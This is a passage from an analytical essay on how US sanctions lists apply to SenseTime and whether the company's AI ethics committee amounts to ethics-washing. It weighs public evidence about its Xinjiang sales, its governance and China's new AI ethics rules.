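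The Treasury could probably have avoided this by designating the parent company. It designated SenseTime Group Limited for owning or controlling, "directly or indirectly", a surveillance company, Shenzhen SenseTime. The parent wholly owns SenseTime Group Limited, so it indirectly owns Shenzhen SenseTime too and seems to meet the same test. The Treasury did not explain in the release or the notice why it chose the subsidiary. It may have made a mistake, or it may have wanted to send a warning without forcing Americans to sell. In the *Amendments to the Prospectus*, SenseTime warned investors that it could not rule out the parent being designated later.

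Many people assumed that the ban already covered the shares. The Standard, for example, reported in January 2022 that US investors could not buy them. A year later, the index provider FTSE Russell stated that US sanctions were not at that time "prohibiting US investors from holding shares" in SenseTime. IPVM (2023) quotes this statement and attributes it to a letter that FTSE Russell had received from the Treasury. The Treasury's position is therefore known only at second hand, but the account is credible because it agrees with OFAC's published entry and the guidance that the lawyers cited.

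The share price rose by as much as 21% on 27 January 2023, after the confirmation. If investors had already believed the lawyers, it should have made little difference. The jump suggests that uncertainty about the designation had been holding the price down, even though the designation never legally applied to the shares. IPVM called the arrangement a "legal loophole", which fairly describes its effect. But SenseTime had already published a prospectus for the parent's shares when the Treasury named the subsidiary, so it had not moved the listing to another company to escape the ban.

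The shares have since become more accessible to international funds. SenseTime (2026) announced that, after the market closed on 27 February 2026, its shares would join the MSCI China Index, a benchmark many institutional investors use.

### The Pentagon's list

In January 2025 the Pentagon added SenseTime to its list of "Chinese military companies", along with Tencent and the battery maker CATL, SecurityWeek reported. The list is named after Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act. SenseTime said the decision had no factual basis. It had told investors in 2021 that its products were for civilian and commercial use, not for any military application.

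The Pentagon replaced that list on 8 June 2026, adding 65 entities and removing ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). SenseTime stayed on the list, and its entry now included reasons. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes SenseTime as indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the commission that supervises China's state-owned enterprises. It also calls the company a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining civilian and military technology, because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

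These reasons have nothing to do with Uyghurs or surveillance, and they are weak evidence of military work. The Pentagon identifies no product, contract or military customer. It describes Yitu and Tencent as affiliated with the Chinese army but makes no such claim about SenseTime, which it lists on the same two grounds as Alibaba and Baidu. The tie to SASAC is at least plausible. The fund that committed $200 million in December 2021 acted under a mandate from that commission, and a related state fund already held SenseTime shares. The Pentagon doesn't specify which tie it means, but if it means the one through these funds, the Treasury's designation may have deepened a connection that the Pentagon now cites against the company.

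The Section 1260H list mainly affects defence procurement. From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with companies on it, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. It is the only one of the three US lists that names the Hong Kong-traded parent company, but it does not stop anyone from trading the shares.

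SenseTime companies were on all three lists in June 2026. The Pentagon's notice confirms this for its own list. The evidence for the other two is weaker because it comes from private trackers that copy government data. SpyLedger still showed SenseTime Group Limited on the NS-CMIC list, and FEOC Platform still showed Beijing SenseTime on the Entity List.

| List | First listed | Company named | What the list restricts |
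|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | October 2019 | Beijing SenseTime | Supplying it with US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence |
| NS-CMIC list (Treasury) | December 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited | Trading by US persons in its public securities, of which it had none when listed |
| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | January 2025 | SenseTime Group Inc., the listed parent | Pentagon contracts with it, directly from June 2026 and indirectly from June 2027 |

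## Is the ethics committee ethics-washing?

Whether the committee counts as ethics-washing depends partly on the definition, because some writers define the term by a company's motives and others by its behaviour alone.

### What the word means

In an early criticism, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were treating ethics as an easy substitute. Ben Green, introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), applies the term "ethics-washing" to companies that embrace the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation "without committing to ethical behavior". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as occurring when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

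Because outsiders can seldom prove what a company intends, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define ethics-washing without reference to intentions. They say a company is ethics-washing if it signals a commitment to ethics and does not act in ways sufficiently aligned with that signal. They don't settle how much alignment is sufficient, but they suggest that it depends on how wide the gap is and how much harm it could do. By that standard, SenseTime, which has sold face search to the police as well as selfie filters, has less room for exaggeration than a company that sells only selfie filters.

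An ethics-washing company breaks the standards it professes while offering its principles or its ethics body to investors, customers or governments as a reason to trust it. A company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics-washing. Hypocrisy is similar, but a hypocrite need not gain anything by professing standards they break.

Weak governance is a separate problem. An understaffed committee may do honest work, and a company that describes it accurately misleads nobody. But if the company advertises more than the committee can deliver, the staff's sincerity doesn't excuse it. Biddle and colleagues think a company can be ethics-washing even when its ethics office has real power, for example if the office applies its principles only when that is convenient.

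SenseTime promises to protect human rights and deploy technology "without prejudice", so it should be judged on more than whether it obeys the law. Yet it has tended to defend its record by citing legal compliance. It said in its 2021 prospectus that its sales in Xinjiang complied with Chinese law, and in its reply to the US Treasury it stressed its compliance with applicable laws. This doesn't answer a charge about human rights when the law permits the surveillance.

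Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) calls the opposite mistake "ethics bashing", which means trivialising ethics, for instance by treating it as nothing more than a façade for bad behaviour. Concluding that SenseTime's committee must be a sham simply because the company sells to the police would be ethics bashing.

### Who makes the charge

Hardly anyone has accused SenseTime by name of ethics-washing. Angela Daly, a law scholar then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, comes closest. In GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), she contrasted the fairness clauses in two Chinese statements of AI principles with the use of facial recognition on Uyghurs, and concluded that "ethics washing" is not confined to the West. She also cited a 2018 newsletter in naming SenseTime as a reported supplier to surveillance operations in Xinjiang. But Daly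 was writing about China as a whole, before the US sanctions listing and so before SenseTime had an ethics committee or code.

*Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati 2021), a study for the German think tank MERICS, found it unclear whether Chinese companies' ethics declarations were changing their research and development or were "empty commitments" that served only their reputation. Its main example is Megvii, SenseTime's rival. Uyghur groups have focused on SenseTime's conduct. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Welcomes Latest Magnitsky Sanctions on Perpetrators of Uyghur Genocide* (2021) called SenseTime one of several companies "implementing blanket surveillance of Uyghurs" and did not mention the company's ethics committee.

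The case against the committee therefore has to be put together from these separate criticisms. The full case is that SenseTime's conduct conflicted with its stated principles, that the committee lacks the independence, power or openness to stop such conduct, and that the ethics work serves mainly to protect the company's reputation.

### Did SenseTime act against its principles?

The best evidence is the patent application of July 2019, which gives the example of searching for a bearded Uyghur in sunglasses. Such a tool is very hard to reconcile with a promise to deploy technology without prejudice. The company's majority stake in a security business in Urumqi and its sales to customers in Xinjiang are weaker evidence because nobody has published what those customers received.

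The Uyghur Human Rights Project's accusation goes beyond this evidence. The group's statement welcomed the Treasury designation on the day it was made and offered no evidence of its own about SenseTime. Arcesati writes more carefully that SenseTime, among others, has been "associated with the development of" software that tracks minorities, which is about as much as the public evidence supports.

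SenseTime's best reply is that nearly all the documented conduct predates the committee and the code, so it could not have broken the code. By its own figures, the company also made no sales in Xinjiang in the first half of 2021, which is consistent with the new rules working.

This reply has some force, but SenseTime has weakened it by dating its ethical principles to 2017. Either the patent application broke those principles, or they did not rule out discrimination and the company's ethics were weaker than its chronology suggests. The white paper and the ethics handbook also do not attribute the end of sales in Xinjiang to the committee, and the US listing and the bad publicity could explain it just as well.

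So the conflict between principle and conduct is fairly clear for 2019 and largely undocumented since. That leaves open whether the committee changed anything.

### Could the committee have stopped it?

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethics frameworks from empty ones. SenseTime's published material allows a rough comparison.

| Wagner's criterion | SenseTime's public record |
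|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by all relevant stakeholders | Partly met: academics and industry bodies take part, but the ethics section of the 2024 report names no Uyghur or human rights group |
| Independent external oversight | Partly met: an unnamed outside party audited the system in 2024, but the report gives no findings |
| Transparent procedures on why decisions were taken | Partly met: the procedure is public, the decisions are not |
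| A stable and justified list of standards | Largely met: the same three principles since 2020 |
| No substitution of ethics for human rights | Unclear: the principles include human rights, alongside respect for differences between countries |
| A clear statement of what happens when the commitments and the law conflict | Mostly unmet: the top risk grade bans lawful products that break the principles, but the grades don't cover a legal order to break them |

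The last criterion matters most here. An ethics team in China can refuse a chess robot without upsetting anyone powerful, but refusing the police is harder. Arcesati points out that the government is often a major client of these companies as well as their regulator and supporter. The companies have little room to push back, and political, financial and reputational incentives to supply what the security services want.

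On paper, SenseTime's arrangement is still much stronger than some that critics have called ethics-washing. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it after nine days. The council's unpaid volunteers were to meet four times a year and could only make recommendations, which Google's developers were free to ignore. Biddle and colleagues treat the council as a merely symbolic ethics office, because removing it would have disrupted nothing. Under SenseTime's rules, removing the ethics team would stop all AI product launches, because the team must approve every product before release.

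However, the test only works if the company follows the rules. Biddle and colleagues would ask, among other things, whether an ethics office ever uses its right to refuse. Neither SenseTime's handbook nor the ethics section of its 2024 report gives an example of a refusal. The same report discloses a corruption lawsuit filed that year against the group and its employees, so the company does publish some awkward facts. It could also publish the number of products its ethics team has rejected, without naming customers.

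The report also states that SenseTime regularly visits customers after a launch to confirm that the product has not caused ethical problems. If these visits reach police users, the company should know whether they search by ethnicity, and it could no longer say, as it did in 2019, that it was unaware of such use. But its chief executive said that year that police had bought the technology through third parties, and a visit to a reseller would reveal very little about how the police use it.

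Outside members could in principle make up for some of this, but readers can't judge how much without knowing who they are. Arcesati reports that one of the international experts Megvii listed on its own ethics committee said he had never joined. The best-known outsider at SenseTime is Xue Lan, the independent director who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. According to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, he also leads the board's nomination and corporate governance committees, but he is not known to sit on the ethics committee. Stock exchange rules concern a director's independence from management, but in this case it matters more whether anyone involved is independent of the state.

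It is also possible that SenseTime's reviewers are sincere. Arcesati writes that many Chinese companies do not seem to find the state's use of AI in policing troubling. China's leadership sees security and stability as collective goods that come before individual rights, so it sees no contradiction between AI ethics and the surveillance of Uyghurs. If the reviewers share this view, they could apply every rule in good faith and still approve ethnicity recognition.

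That would clear the reviewers of cynicism, but it would not clear the company. Biddle and colleagues measure a company against whatever values it has advertised, and SenseTime has advertised human rights and freedom from prejudice to readers worldwide. It could say it meant "human rights" in the Chinese government's sense, but it would be much harder to find a sense of "without prejudice" that allows the police to search for Uyghurs.

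### Is the ethics work mainly for reputation?

The timing looks bad. When SenseTime responded to being put on the US Entity List in 2019, it said it was developing an ethics code, and it set up the committee three months later. In January 2021 it cited the code when BBC News asked about the patent application. It released its report on "balanced development" in Singapore in November 2021, after filing for its share sale but before opening it. A month later it cited its "AI Ethics Council" in its response to the Treasury.

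Some of SenseTime's own descriptions also suggest ethics-washing. Its November 2021 release lists "concept publicity" among the committee's duties, and its ethics web page now promotes ethics governance as a way to "build stronger market trust".

But the timing is weak evidence, because many organizations were publishing AI principles then. Green cites a review of 36 prominent statements of AI principles in which the number published each year rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. In China, the science ministry's expert group issued national principles in June 2019, and Megvii published its own in July. SenseTime says it started on its code at about the same time, before the US listing. It would probably have produced one even if the US had never acted.

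Ethics work motivated by reputation can also have real effects. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office gains power when customers, governments or investors put pressure on the company, because the company then needs the office. A committee created in response to sanctions could therefore have more power than one created out of good intentions. To prove that the ethics work is *mainly* for show, a critic would have to show that it changes little inside the company, and the evidence for that would be in the review decisions, which are unpublished.

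The December 2021 statement is the most damaging evidence. In it, SenseTime answered a specific allegation about software by pointing to its ethics council, without saying that the council had ever examined the software, the patent application or the customers in Xinjiang. The full charge, that the committee is a sham, remains unproven. But SenseTime has repeatedly offered its ethics work as reassurance about allegations that, as far as its statements show, the committee never investigated.

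### Outside recognition

SenseTime's defenders can point to outside recognition besides the UN guide that lists the company's code. According to SenseTime's report for 2024, the company won an inclusion award at the UN's AI for Good summit, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, chose its financial language model as an outstanding case. The report also lists several certificates for information security and privacy management.

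These honours are real, but none concerns the disputed conduct. The UN guide used the code as a reference and did not check whether the company followed it. The awards went to particular applications. A privacy certificate covers how a company manages personal data, but police could still run discriminatory searches on a well-managed database. SenseTime's entry into the MSCI China Index in February 2026 reflects its market value, not an assessment of its ethics.

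In 2024 the science and technology ethics working group of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance named SenseTime an outstanding member. The award is awkward because GISWatch had contrasted the alliance's draft pledge of fairness with the use of facial recognition on Uyghurs. Arcesati writes that a research institute under the country's industry ministry leads the alliance, so the award is weak evidence that SenseTime can refuse the state.

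### China's own ethics rules

SenseTime was ahead of the law when it set up its committee in 2020, which counts in its favour. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published a draft regulation, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). A final trial version followed in April 2026.

The draft requires companies with the necessary resources to set up an AI ethics committee, fund it, staff it and ensure that it works independently. Its members must include experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. In the general procedure, at least five members meet to consider a project, and the committee must approve it, reject it or send it back for revision within 30 days. Two members are enough for low-risk projects. The committee normally checks approved work at least once a year.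 For activities on a government list, the authorities also convene a panel of experts to examine the committee's decision.

Some of the draft's requirements are stricter than SenseTime's own procedure. In the company's flowchart, the ethics team decides on a product, but the draft would require the committee itself to decide on any project that poses more than everyday risks. The reviewers must also look for bias and discrimination, which on a plain reading should cover ethnicity recognition.

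The draft is less promising on human rights. Its list of principles includes the right to life, fairness and intellectual property, but not human rights in general or privacy. SenseTime may have been adapting to the draft when it added a design requirement on intellectual property to its December 2025 handbook and dropped the separate one on human rights. According to the translators at Georgetown University, the reviews should confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". A committee with that duty has little basis for refusing a surveillance system that the party wants. As these rules take effect, having a committee will also be weaker evidence of SenseTime's own commitment, because the law will require one anyway.

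### Does a political motive matter?

SenseTime said in 2021 that it regretted being caught in the middle of geopolitical tension. It probably was, because the US and China are rivals in AI and the US government had reasons to restrain a leading Chinese company regardless of what that company had done in Xinjiang.

The US government's motives matter only where it is the source of a claim. A reader who distrusts it can reasonably give little weight to the Commerce Department's 2019 finding or to the Treasury's claim that SenseTime had actually developed ethnicity recognition. But Leon Technology itself told its investors about the joint venture in Urumqi, and SenseTime wrote the patent application and disclosed its Xinjiang sales in its own prospectus.

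SenseTime might also complain that the US singled it out while other companies did similar things. That may be true, and it may be unfair, but SenseTime may still have done what the US accused it of.

### What an investor could ask

Investors can sometimes get information about a company that the public cannot. In *Silverlake in China* (2023), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, students decide what SenseTime's American backers should have done after the US added the company to its Entity List in 2019. Silver Lake, a US private equity firm, had helped lead a $620 million investment in SenseTime in May 2018. Fourteen public pension funds held indirect stakes through Silver Lake, including funds for teachers in Texas and public employees in Florida. Students play Silver Lake's executives, its investor relations team, the Florida pension board, MIT or a congressional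 commission on China.

The case quotes a US State Department spokesperson who urged companies doing business in China to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out whether their business contributes to abuses and acting on the answer. It takes for granted that SenseTime supplies technology for surveillance in Xinjiang, but an investor would do better to begin by establishing that. Useful questions for SenseTime would include:

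- What did the joint venture in Urumqi sell, to whom, and did SenseTime keep licensing software to it after selling its stake?
- Which customers accounted for the sales in Xinjiang, and can they still use what they bought?
- Did SenseTime ever build the search described in the patent application, and does any current product include it?
- What risk grade did police face search receive, and has the ethics team ever refused or withdrawn a police product?
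- Who are the outside members of the committee?
- Who carried out the 2024 audit, did it cover police customers, and may the investor read it?
- What would SenseTime do if a police contract required ethnicity recognition?

SenseTime's white paper, its handbook and the ethics section of its 2024 report answer none of these questions. They name no police contract that the company turned down and no outside audit of its work in Xinjiang. Confidentiality could explain some of these omissions, but SenseTime could still answer an investor who signs a confidentiality agreement. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer critical questions in good faith, and that failing to do so is a reason to believe it is ethics-washing, though not proof.

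American investors had more leverage in 2019 than they have now. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites commentators who thought that losing US funds could hurt companies like SenseTime far more than losing US components, which they could easily buy elsewhere. By its share sale in December 2021, SenseTime had replaced much of the US money with commitments from Chinese state funds, which are unlikely to question its sales to the police.
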